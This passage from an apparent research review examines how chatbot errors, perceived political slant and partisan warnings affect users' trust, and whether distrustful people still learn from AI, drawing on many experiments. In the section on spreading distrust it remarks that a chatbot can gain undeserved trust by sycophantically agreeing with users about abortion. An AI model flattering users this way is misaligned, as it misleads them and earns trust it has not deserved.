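Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the minor ones, a small difference. Freel and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.04 for severity, meaning that severity accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust that the other factors leave unexplained, but their test statistic implies only about 1%. Both trust averages seem to include people who saw no mistake, which would shrink the difference between them.

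Severity mattered much more when the mistake came last. Trust then averaged 2.72 after a severe mistake and 3.35 after a minor one. The effect was clearest in the military setting, where a severe mistake on the last image left trust 0.85 points lower than in a group that had seen no mistakes, equivalent to about 21 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A minor mistake in the same position did not measurably reduce trust, which was very slightly higher than in the groups without mistakes. In the social media setting, the loss from a severe late mistake was 0.55 points and not statistically significant.

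One error in 14 can therefore leave trust unchanged or lower it by about a fifth of the scale, depending on how bad the error is and when it comes. One participant complained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." None of these errors involved the participants' identity, so a difference in severity alone could produce a gap this large between an identity-laden error and a routine one.

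Timing could mislead a researcher too. A user who takes offence at an answer about priests may close the chatbot immediately, so that answer is the last one they see. A user who gets a wrong train time may get five more answers, all good, before anyone asks about trust. A survey at the end of each conversation would then show lower trust after the religious answer partly because that answer came last. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, so they can't tell whether late mistakes inherently reduce trust more or whether correct verdicts made up for the early ones. They also cite earlier robot studies with conflicting results on whether early or late failures do more harm.

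### The same mistakes for Black and white users

The closest thing to a direct test is *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023), which tested the same errors on 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice assistants. Microaggressions are everyday slights, often unintended, that convey a low opinion of someone's group. A common example is being misunderstood or having to repeat oneself because of how one speaks.

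Over Zoom, participants tested what they believed was a new voice assistant, but a researcher was choosing its replies. They asked it for things like the weather, a restaurant or a song. It got one of 14 replies wrong for a randomly chosen half of the participants and five wrong for the other half. For example, it set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30 and played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's. The higher error rate, about 36%, was meant to be realistic for Black users. Wenzel and colleagues took it from a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that five large companies' speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

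Black participants rated the assistant 5.30 on average after one error and 4.46 after five. The difference is nearly one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. White participants rated it 4.77 after one error and 5.06 after five, a difference small enough to be chance. Black participants rated the assistant higher than white participants did after one error, so a general dislike of voice assistants can't explain their lower ratings after five.

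Hearing five errors rather than one also left Black participants more self-conscious and in a less positive mood, and it lowered their self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their group. White participants showed little change on most measures, though their individual self-esteem also fell by a smaller amount.

This study supports the idea behind part two, because practically identical errors affected one group of users much more than another. But it is a limited test of the claim about chatbots. Participants evaluated the assistant immediately afterwards, and such evaluations are related to trust but aren't the same thing. With about 27 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Five errors in 14 replies is also a pattern, so the study can't establish what a single error would do.

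Identity may not be the whole explanation either. Black users have probably encountered more of these errors before, and a user who has repeatedly seen voice assistants fail people like them has good reason to treat another failure as evidence that the product wasn't built for them. That would be an inference from experience, like the suspicion of slant in the Bayesian model, rather than a feeling of being insulted as a member of a group. The lower self-esteem suggests that feeling insulted played a part, but the experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

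The result also shows that the claim, as people usually state it, overlooks errors on routine questions that touch on a user's identity. None of the questions in the experiment were about race, and asking for a timer is routine, but the failure touched on the user's identity because of what it seemed to imply about their speech. A chatbot operator who watches for trouble only on politics, religion and health would miss similar errors, such as repeatedly getting a user's name wrong or treating their dialect as bad English.

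### What users say about these failures

In a diary and interview study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African Americans to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. When errors occurred, 77% felt frustrated and about half felt angry. All but two had changed the way they spoke so that a device would understand them.

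The study had no comparison group, and white users get frustrated with voice assistants too. Mengesha and colleagues also chose participants who already believed that errors happened because of how they spoke. Yet when asked which personal attributes came to mind after an error, only six of the 30 chose their race, and six chose their region or location. Participants were also asked whether they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people of their racial group. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed and eight strongly disagreed. Even in this group, many people evidently saw some errors as routine.

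Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Just over half said they had experienced cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion when using speech technology. The share ranged from 44% in Atlanta to 72% in Tucson, where most participants were Native American. Half said they stopped using the technology when it failed. The question listed this as a way of coping, alongside repeating oneself and speaking more slowly, so some may have meant that they stopped only temporarily.

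Such failures do not seem to have ended these users' trust altogether, since 76% were willing to provide voice recordings to help improve the technology and another 18% said they might be. Nearly two thirds said they would pay for a version that understood dialects better. Most still expected speech recognition to get their words right at least three quarters of the time. They felt left out and were often angry about it, but many seem to have thought that the problem could be fixed and that fixing it was worth their effort.

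Some participants blamed themselves. One in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Another in Tucson described always wondering what they were doing wrong, even though they knew the fault wasn't theirs. Users who blame themselves may trust the technology more than it deserves. A trust survey would then show little damage from an error that had hurt the user a good deal.

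Mishearing someone is still different from telling them something they believe is false. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024), an interview study, mentions a case somewhat closer to a chatbot's answer, in which users felt disrespected because an assistant didn't understand the names of important figures in their culture. But even there the assistant made no claim that the user could dispute. Misheard users can be certain that the machine got it wrong because they know what they said, while a user who hears something unwelcome about the history of the priesthood can't be as certain and might look it up.

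### What a direct test would need

The missing experiment could use the measures from the robot game, which recorded whether people relied on the robot in each round as well as their opinions of it. It could also follow Wenzel and colleagues in showing the same errors to people whose identity they touch and to people whose identity they don't. For example, both Catholics and non-Catholics could see a false statement about Catholic priests and an equally harmless false statement about lighthouse keepers. If identity matters, the difference between the two errors' effects on trust should be larger among Catholics.

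Matching the errors for severity would be the hardest part. Freel and colleagues asked a separate group to rate how severe each mistake was, which works well for images. But if Catholics rated the severity of a falsehood about priests, their ratings would include the offence it caused, and matching on those ratings would remove the effect being studied. The raters would have to judge only the practical consequences, such as the time or money someone would lose by believing the answer.

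The experiment would also need to include true answers that some users reject, and to ask users beforehand what they believe and how sure they are.

A study testing this would also have to be large. If the extra loss of trust from an identity-laden error is about as big as the overall effect of severity in Freel's study, roughly 0.22 standard deviations, and each person gives one rating, comparing two groups would take about 670 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether false answers lower trust more on identity-laden questions than on routine ones would take four groups and about 2,700 people. Asking everyone to rate their trust before and after the error would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

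## Perceived political bias and its spread to other subjects

Without a direct test, the best available evidence comes from experiments that made chatbots seem friendlier or more hostile to a user's party and then asked users about trust. The Bayesian model of slant predicts that a user who suspects bias will trust the chatbot less on politics but just as much on nonpolitical subjects such as train times. The experiments fit the prediction about politics, but the prediction about other subjects looks more doubtful, because people seem to judge a source's general ability partly by whether they agree with its politics.

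### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed the belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The researchers told it to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. If the economists are right, participants began the conversation in the "rejected truth" cell of the four-case table.

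Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly showed each participant one of four screens:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that they are not the last word on contested issues. This warning didn't mention a party.
- A third group read a "light" warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side. Republicans read about mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while Democrats read about cable news, X and conservative websites.
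- A fourth group read a "heavy" warning, which reworded the light one and added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. A photograph showed Altman with a politician from the other party.

The facts and photographs were all real, so an honest critic could present the same company as hostile to either party.

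Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning therefore made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (margin of error 16% to 40%), and the light one 23% less. Among people who had firmly held the belief, 34% of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who read the heavy warning.

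Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning about bias did. Participants seem to have cared more about which side the AI was biased toward than about whether AI can be biased.

The heavy warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Someone in the middle of the warned group would rank at about the 46th percentile of the control group. Willingness to use AI again to challenge one's own opinions fell by 0.20 standard deviations, and support for politicians using AI to look up policy information fell by 0.24.

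DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the loss of persuasion from such warnings did not vary detectably with participants' earlier trust in AI, the strength of their party loyalty or their dislike of the other side. It did not differ significantly between the parties either. Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, which fits the left-leaning slant that some researchers have measured in chatbots' answers. But the partisan warnings raised suspicion in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant.

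### A warning is not an error

This experiment varied what people had heard about ChatGPT before they used it, and nobody was shown a mistake. The figure of 0.10 standard deviations is therefore the effect of a warning followed by a short argument, not of a bad political answer.

A real error could do more damage than that, because users would have found the evidence of bias themselves. It could also do less, because users might not see the error as political. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, people mainly blamed an unexplained failure on poor ability, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings gave people a political explanation in advance. ChatGPT contradicted people in all four groups, so comparing the groups can't show how much the contradiction itself reduced trust.

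The fall in persuasion may be rational. In the slant model with the same made-up error rates as before, a user who is 70% sure that priests never had wives, and who has a 20% suspicion of slant, ends up 24% sure after the chatbot says that they did. If a warning had first raised the suspicion to 50%, the user would end up 40% sure. The answer would be about a third less persuasive because the user gave less weight to a source that seemed less reliable, though whether the user should have believed the warning is a separate question.

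### Why warned users argued more

DiGiuseppe and Robison thought a warning might reduce persuasion by leading people to put less effort into the conversation, dismiss what the chatbot told them, or argue back. To test this, they measured how much participants wrote and had another AI model, GPT-5-mini, read 2,010 of the conversations in random pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. Each conversation was compared about 60 times on each quality, and the researchers converted the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

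People who read the heavy warning wrote more and were more argumentative than the control group. There was little evidence that they were more dismissive, although dismissive replies were rare and were scored less reliably. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, but people who had simply inferred that the source was slanted would also have had good reason to question it.

I also hesitate to conclude that suspicious users stay and argue instead of leaving. These participants were paid to complete three rounds, so writing short replies was about the only way they could withdraw. At home they could have closed the window, and the fall in willingness to repeat the exercise suggests that some would have.

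Even so, the people in this experiment who had read the heavy warning trusted AI less and wrote more, so long messages may not be a sign of a satisfied user. Arguing may also make matters worse, as it seemed to in Little and Nunnari's experiment.

### A fellow partisan who disagrees

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second large experiment, in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position, and discussed it with a chatbot, also running GPT-4.1. In its first message, the chatbot took the viewpoint of "many" Democrats or "many" Republicans and stated that it agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed, which produced some unusual conversations, such as a Republican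 chatbot agreeing with a Democrat about gun policy.

Afterwards, trust in AI was highest among people who had talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. The other three groups fell short of that level by these amounts:

| | The chatbot agreed | The chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from the user's party | 0 (comparison group) | −0.495 |
| Chatbot from the other party | −0.447 | −0.255 |

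Kim and colleagues don't state the scale behind these numbers, so −0.495 can't be converted into a percentage. The only trust question they list was asked before the conversation. It asked whether AI systems fairly and accurately represent what someone thinks or says, and about 70% answered "yes" rather than "no", the only two options. The later measure must have had more than two possible answers, because with around 500 people in each group, the standard error for a yes-or-no question could not be much above 0.03, and the reported one is 0.047. That standard error implies that the gap of 0.495 is at most about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

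That could still be a large effect, but Kim and colleagues did not preregister this outcome, and they describe it as exploratory. The figure also compares two groups after the conversation, rather than measuring how far the same people's trust fell. The comparison group had just heard their own side agree with them, which may have raised their trust. If so, flattery accounts for part of the gap, and a chatbot that disagreed lowered trust by less than the full gap.

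A chatbot from the other party was trusted less when it agreed with users (−0.447) than when it disagreed, so contradiction alone does not explain the loss of trust. Averaged over both parties, disagreement lowered trust by only 0.15. Trust depended more on whether the chatbot behaved as people expected a member of its party to behave. It was 0.34 lower, on average, for the two chatbots that defied expectations than for the two that met them.

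A likely reason is that participants thought the unexpected chatbots described the parties inaccurately. They rated how accurately the chatbot represented its party's views, and both unexpected chatbots averaged below the midpoint of the scale, while the other two averaged above it. A Democrat who hears that many Republicans share their position on abortion may be pleased, but may also conclude that the chatbot knows little about Republicans. If so, users lost trust because they thought the chatbot had said something false about a political group, and they took the error as a sign of incompetence rather than hostility.

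Participants' satisfaction with the conversation supports the same conclusion. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.80 lower with the fellow partisan who disagreed than in the comparison group, but only 0.28 lower with the opponent who agreed. Yet both groups trusted AI about equally little afterwards, so a mood spoiled by an argument would not explain their low trust.

The experiment probably understates the effect of open dissent. Only 54% of the people assigned to a chatbot that claimed to share their party but disagreed with them reported that it had mostly disagreed, perhaps because it was so polite. But everyday chatbots don't usually introduce themselves as Democrats or Republicans, so users rarely have such a clear reason to expect agreement.

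Kim and colleagues surveyed most of the participants again at least four weeks later. By then the conversation's effects on how people felt about the two parties had largely disappeared. The researchers didn't ask about trust in AI in the second survey, so their results don't show whether the loss of trust lasts.

### Spread from politics to other subjects

After the answer about married priests, our Catholic user might stop asking the same chatbot for train times, which would mean distrust had spread across subjects. The user might instead begin to doubt a rival company's chatbot on church history, which would mean distrust had spread across systems. Either could happen without the other, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

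The best-known experiment on spread to other subjects, *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), used a task unrelated to politics. Participants had to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps", but the researchers had chosen the blaps at random, so there was nothing to learn. Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four "sources", simple algorithms that they believed were earlier participants.

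Two of the sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other did no better than chance. Participants received feedback after every shape, so they could see how accurate each source was. They then rated the sources' competence at the shape task and, in another round of shapes, repeatedly chose which of two sources to consult. They expected to be paid according to their performance.

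| Source | Correct on shapes | Agreed on politics | Rated competence (out of 100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 80% | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| Like-minded but guessing | 50% | 80% | 69 | 30% |
| Opposed but accurate | 80% | 20% | 63 | 24% |
| Opposed and guessing | 50% | 20% | 56 | 13% |

Participants thought a politically like-minded source who was guessing was better at the shape task than a politically opposed source who was usually right, and they consulted the like-minded source more often. Marks and colleagues found the same pattern in a second sample. They explain it as a halo effect, in which a good or bad impression in one area affects judgments in another.

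This result contradicts the slant model's prediction about train times. People who dislike a source's politics may not judge its honesty about politics separately from its skill at everything else.

But the experiment made politics easier to notice than accuracy. Each participant saw a given source classify only 20 shapes, so an accurate source got about 16 right and a guessing one about 10. The political gap was twice as large, because like-minded sources agreed with the participant about 16 times out of 20 and opposed ones about four times. The analysis also excluded 57 of the 154 people who completed the first stage because they had not correctly identified which sources were similar to them, so those who remained had all paid attention to similarity. I expect spillover in ordinary life to be weaker than the table suggests, although probably not absent.

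The spillover also came after a long pattern of disagreement, whereas the claim about chatbots concerns a single answer. Without, for comparison, a source whose politics were unknown, it's impossible to tell whether people trusted politically opposed sources less or like-minded ones more.

Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, did include that comparison. In their largest study, 1,776 people read about a writer with a best-selling book on abortion, who had either a medical degree and long research experience or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Some participants learned that the writer shared their view of abortion, some learned that the writer held the opposite view, and others learned nothing about the writer's view.

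The author's views accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, and the author's qualifications for about 8%. A well-qualified author whose views were unknown received an average trust rating of 4.92. If that author disagreed with the participant, the rating was 4.01, almost the same as for a poorly qualified author with unknown views (3.98). A poorly qualified author who agreed with the participant received 5.05.

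Agreement added about as much trust (1.07 points) as disagreement removed (0.91). This is evidence against assuming that trust is always easier to lose than to gain. It also means that a chatbot can gain a lot of undeserved trust by sycophantically agreeing with people about abortion.

The author's subject was abortion, so the effect on trust does not clearly show that political distrust spreads to other subjects, although people often cite findings like this as evidence that it does. Someone who believes that abortion is wrong may reasonably suspect that a researcher who defends it has misjudged the evidence on it. The study does offer slight evidence of wider spread. Participants thought that an author who shared their views had spent longer studying the topic and had a more relevant education, even though they had read about the author's actual background. These effects were much smaller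 than the effect on trust.

A better test comes from a real political act by a scientific source, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in October 2020. In an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some Americans, but not others, about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less and asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines when Zhang offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, if at all.

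Zhang's experiment is valuable because it measured reliance as well as trust, and because it found that distrust spread to scientists who had endorsed nobody. But vaccines were already a partisan subject by then, so the experiment doesn't show that people would also distrust *Nature* on a nonpolitical subject, such as the age of a fossil. Endorsing a candidate is also a more open and deliberate choice of side than a chatbot's unwelcome answer about immigration.

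There is little evidence on whether distrust of chatbots spreads from politics to other subjects. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured general trust by asking whether AI provides reliable information, without mentioning politics. The heavy warning reduced general trust by less than half as much as it reduced support for politicians using AI on policy (0.10 against 0.24 standard deviations). This is roughly consistent with most of the distrust staying with politics and some spreading further. But the two questions differ in other ways, and people who have just argued about tax cuts may still have politics in mind when they answer a general question. DiGiuseppe and Robison suspect that accusations of partisan bias matter less on subjects such as career advice. Nobody has tested whether warned users would rely on a chatbot for nonpolitical information such as a train time.

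### Spread from one AI system to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied whether people who learn that one AI system used in government has failed expect a different system to fail too, and whether they generalize this way more than they would about human officials. The paper reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants.

In one study, participants read a news story, adapted from a real one about an algorithm, in which a disabled woman in Arkansas had her weekly home care cut from 56 hours to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes with disability benefits in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar studies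 of social security payments and fraud detection found gaps of about the same size, and the gap was no smaller among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as all alike. Social psychologists have long known that people notice more variety within groups they belong to than within other groups, and participants saw algorithms as a group they didn't belong to. In a further study, participants rated algorithms doing a government job as more alike than people doing the same job (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). This difference statistically accounted for most of the extra generalization. Participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge did not predict who would generalize more.

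One weakness of these comparisons is that everyone read about a failure. If people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes than officials, they would rate the Kentucky algorithm worse even without hearing about Arkansas. Longoni and colleagues addressed this in another study by telling some participants that the systems, or the people, had little in common. The gap between algorithms and humans disappeared. That information should not have changed a general dislike of algorithms, so the result supports their explanation.

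The political experiments provide less evidence than they seem to that distrust spreads from one chatbot to AI generally. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study talked to one chatbot and then reported their trust in AI, but many may have answered with that chatbot in mind. DiGiuseppe and Robison found lower trust in AI chatbots generally, but their light warning described "large language models like ChatGPT", so participants who believed it were applying it as written.

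For AI, there is currently better evidence that distrust spreads across systems than across subjects. Longoni and colleagues tested spread across systems repeatedly, with different samples and an experimental check on the explanation, while the strongest evidence that distrust spreads from politics to unrelated subjects concerns sources that participants took to be human. However, the algorithms in Longoni and colleagues' studies made ordinary errors, such as miscalculating benefits and wrongly accusing people of fraud, which did serious harm but did not contradict anyone's politics or religion. The second system also did the same kind of work as the first.

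Perceived slant might spread differently. A user who thinks one algorithm is bad at arithmetic may well doubt the next one, but a Republican who decides that ChatGPT favours Democrats might look for a chatbot from a company with friendlier politics. Another system would then gain from ChatGPT's loss. DiGiuseppe and Robison raise the similar possibility that perceived bias may affect which chatbot people choose in the first place. A user who blames the whole industry, or the universities and newspapers that supply much of the training data, would have no chatbot to switch to. The outcome probably depends on whom the user holds responsible, and the heavy warning gave participants reason to blame both a biased training set and a chief executive.

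The result about dissimilar systems suggests that someone introducing a new chatbot to a distrustful population could explain to users who have had a bad experience elsewhere how the new system differs, if it really does. Government agencies often buy or build their systems separately, so an error in Arkansas's system may reveal little about Kentucky's. But chatbots with different names often run on the same underlying model, and users who expect one to repeat another's mistakes are then probably right.

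## Do distrustful people still learn from AI?

People can learn from a chatbot they distrust, though the slant model predicts that they will learn much less. With the same made-up error rates as before, a slanted chatbot still answers 60% of identity-laden questions correctly, so even a user who is certain of the slant has some reason to listen. If that user starts out 70% sure that priests never had wives, hearing from the chatbot that they once did should lower the figure to 61%. The same answer would lower it to 11% for a user with no suspicion of slant.

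Experiments broadly agree, and in some, distrust matters less than these numbers suggest. But most participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money, and the people who distrust AI most may never talk to one.

### Who distrusts AI

In the United States, most people have little trust in AI. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked 1,397 adults in March how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. Only 21% answered "most" or "almost all" of the time:

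| Group | Most or almost all of the time | Hardly ever |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 29% |
| Democrats | 20% | 28% |
| Independents | 21% | 25% |
| Four-year college degree | 22% | 19% |
| No four-year degree | 19% | 32% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 18% | 36% |
| Household income over $200,000 | 32% | 17% |
| Know a good amount about AI | 26% | 20% |
| Know hardly anything about AI | 12% | 44% |

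Income and knowledge of AI make a large difference here, and party makes almost none. Other questions show modest party gaps. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI and that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expect AI to make online news and information less accurate.

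Trust is even lower for political information. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, analysed an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. Only 12% trusted AI chatbots for political information at least most of the time, and over half almost never did.

Low trust doesn't keep people from using AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Some of them presumably belong to the distrustful majority, and a trust survey would poorly predict how much those people rely on AI.

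### Distrust of AI, of its makers and of its sources

A user can distrust AI itself, the companies that make it, or the experts and news outlets whose findings it reports. Each kind of distrust follows a different political pattern.

In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual poll on corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024. By 2026, Republicans' views had improved and Democrats' had become much worse (The Washington Times, 2026).

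Democrats and Republicans already differed in how much they trust experts and the press. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a partisan divide in trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but not in opinion on AI itself. In Shin's survey, more than half of Democrats trusted traditional media for political information, compared with about a quarter of Republicans. About one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots.

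A Democrat and a Republican may give a chatbot the same low rating for different reasons. The Democrat may dislike the company behind it, while the Republican may dislike the newspapers and scientists it cites. Quoting a public health agency might reassure the Democrat but put off the Republican.

Distrust of experts can make people more receptive to a chatbot. In a 2025 experiment by Benjamin Horne, people with low trust in news organizations responded more to warning labels on news when the labels came from a generic AI than when they came from other sources. People who think journalists are liars may see AI as a way to get information without relying on them, as long as it doesn't quote them.

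### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people learn from a politically unfriendly chatbot. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then asked a fact-checking chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again.

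The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and answered from a left-leaning viewpoint, and the other used right-leaning outlets and a right-leaning viewpoint. Participants weren't told that the chatbots had a political slant, but they saw a list of example outlets, such as *Mother Jones* or Breitbart, and coloured badges that marked each source as left or right. Most participants correctly perceived the difference. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots.

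Trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points on average when a chatbot correctly identified it as true, and fell by 0.78 when the chatbot correctly identified it as false. For most headlines, whether the chatbot's politics matched the participant's made little difference.

The exception was true headlines that favoured the other side. Trust in these rose less when participants thought the chatbot was far from them politically than when they thought it was more moderate. As a rough estimate from He and colleagues' fitted model, each extra point of perceived distance from the chatbot reduced the gain by about 0.1 for a headline four points from the participant's own position on a seven-point political scale. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

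This exception is small, but it covers our Catholic user if they already suspect the chatbot of hostility to the church, because they would then be hearing an unwelcome truth from a source they see as unfriendly.

Political distance is also a weak form of distrust. A liberal can see that a chatbot relies on Breitbart and still believe it reports facts correctly, especially since both chatbots also had to cite fact-checking organizations where possible. The explicit partisan warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment reduced persuasion more, though ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect even with the heavy warning.

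### People also followed the wrong verdicts

The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues sometimes made mistakes, and participants tended to believe those too. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. When a chatbot wrongly called a false headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.45 points.

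These mistakes show that the chatbots' answers affected participants' ratings. No group rated the headlines twice without a fact-check, so the main result might have come from participants simply taking a second look. But that can't explain why ratings of true headlines went up after one verdict and down after the other.

The result is less reassuring because people also followed some of the chatbots' mistaken verdicts. Many seem to have deferred to an unfriendly source rather than judged whether each verdict was correct. They ended up better informed on average because the chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline.

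The same willingness to listen may not help people when the chatbot is less accurate. He and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which ChatGPT, without web search, labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. Its fact-checks did not significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones.

### AI dialogues with conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than headlines, because people often believe them for years and expect official sources to deny them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They rated it again after talking with a chatbot that argued against it.

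In the newer of two experiments, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. In a control group that talked to the chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, average confidence fell by only 1.4.

Before the conversation, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. To test whether trust mattered, Costello and colleagues combined this experiment with two of their earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people. The effects, compared with control groups, were:

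| Trust in AI | Fall in confidence in the conspiracy theory |
|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | 10.7 points |
| Average | 14.1 points |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | 17.4 points |

In the newer experiment alone, the effect at low trust was 11.3 points, so distrustful people learned about 60% as much as trusting people. The slant model predicts far less learning for someone convinced that a chatbot is slanted.

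However, "low trust" here means fairly mild distrust. In the newer experiment it is about 2.7 out of 7, between "disagree" and "somewhat disagree". If the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate as trust falls, someone who strongly disagreed would move by about 7 points. The question is also about AI in general, so the answers wouldn't identify a user who likes the technology but thinks a particular company is hostile.

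### Why evidence can work without much trust

A GPT-4 experiment with 1,290 people suggests how the chatbot persuades people who don't trust it. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The only change that clearly mattered was telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, which cut the drop in participants' confidence in their beliefs from 10.9 points to 3.8.

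A good argument can persuade someone who distrusts its source, because they can judge the argument for themselves. For example, someone who thinks a waving flag proves that the moon landings were fake may be persuaded by the explanation that a rod along the top held the flag out.

But evidence doesn't completely replace trust. A participant who reads that the steel in a burning skyscraper reached a certain temperature usually can't verify the number during the chat, so they have to trust that the chatbot didn't invent it. That may be why trust still made a difference. Among people whose confidence didn't fall, some complained that the AI lacked objectivity, while others found its arguments shallow or its evidence insufficient.

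These experiments also offer some evidence on beliefs tied to identity. Among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their beliefs or understanding of the world, confidence fell by 9.8 points more than in the control group, compared with 14.7 points among everyone else. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Among people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief, the effect was 7.3 points. This is a meaningful change, although a belief shared with friends is not always part of a person's identity.

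People can also learn something without changing sides. In the newer experiment, only 23% of people who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, and the average participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false. The change did seem to last, since it was still present two months later in one of the earlier experiments.

### Whether the AI label helps or hurts

People might listen to a chatbot because they see a machine as neutral, or resist it because they don't want a machine to correct them. Two experiments tested this by using an AI to write the replies in every conversation and telling some participants that they were talking to a human, but their results conflicted.

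In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The label made no significant difference to either.

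In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among participants who thought they were talking to an AI, and by 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

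Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source on health questions, and that attitudes to chatbots may have soured since the earlier study. Both explanations are plausible, but the studies also labelled the human source differently, as an expert in the first and a student in the second. The "expert" label may put off someone who believes that experts lied about COVID, while a student has less authority to resent. If so, distrust of experts could have cancelled out any advantage of seeming human in the first study. Nobody has tested this by comparing an AI, an expert and a student on the same subject.

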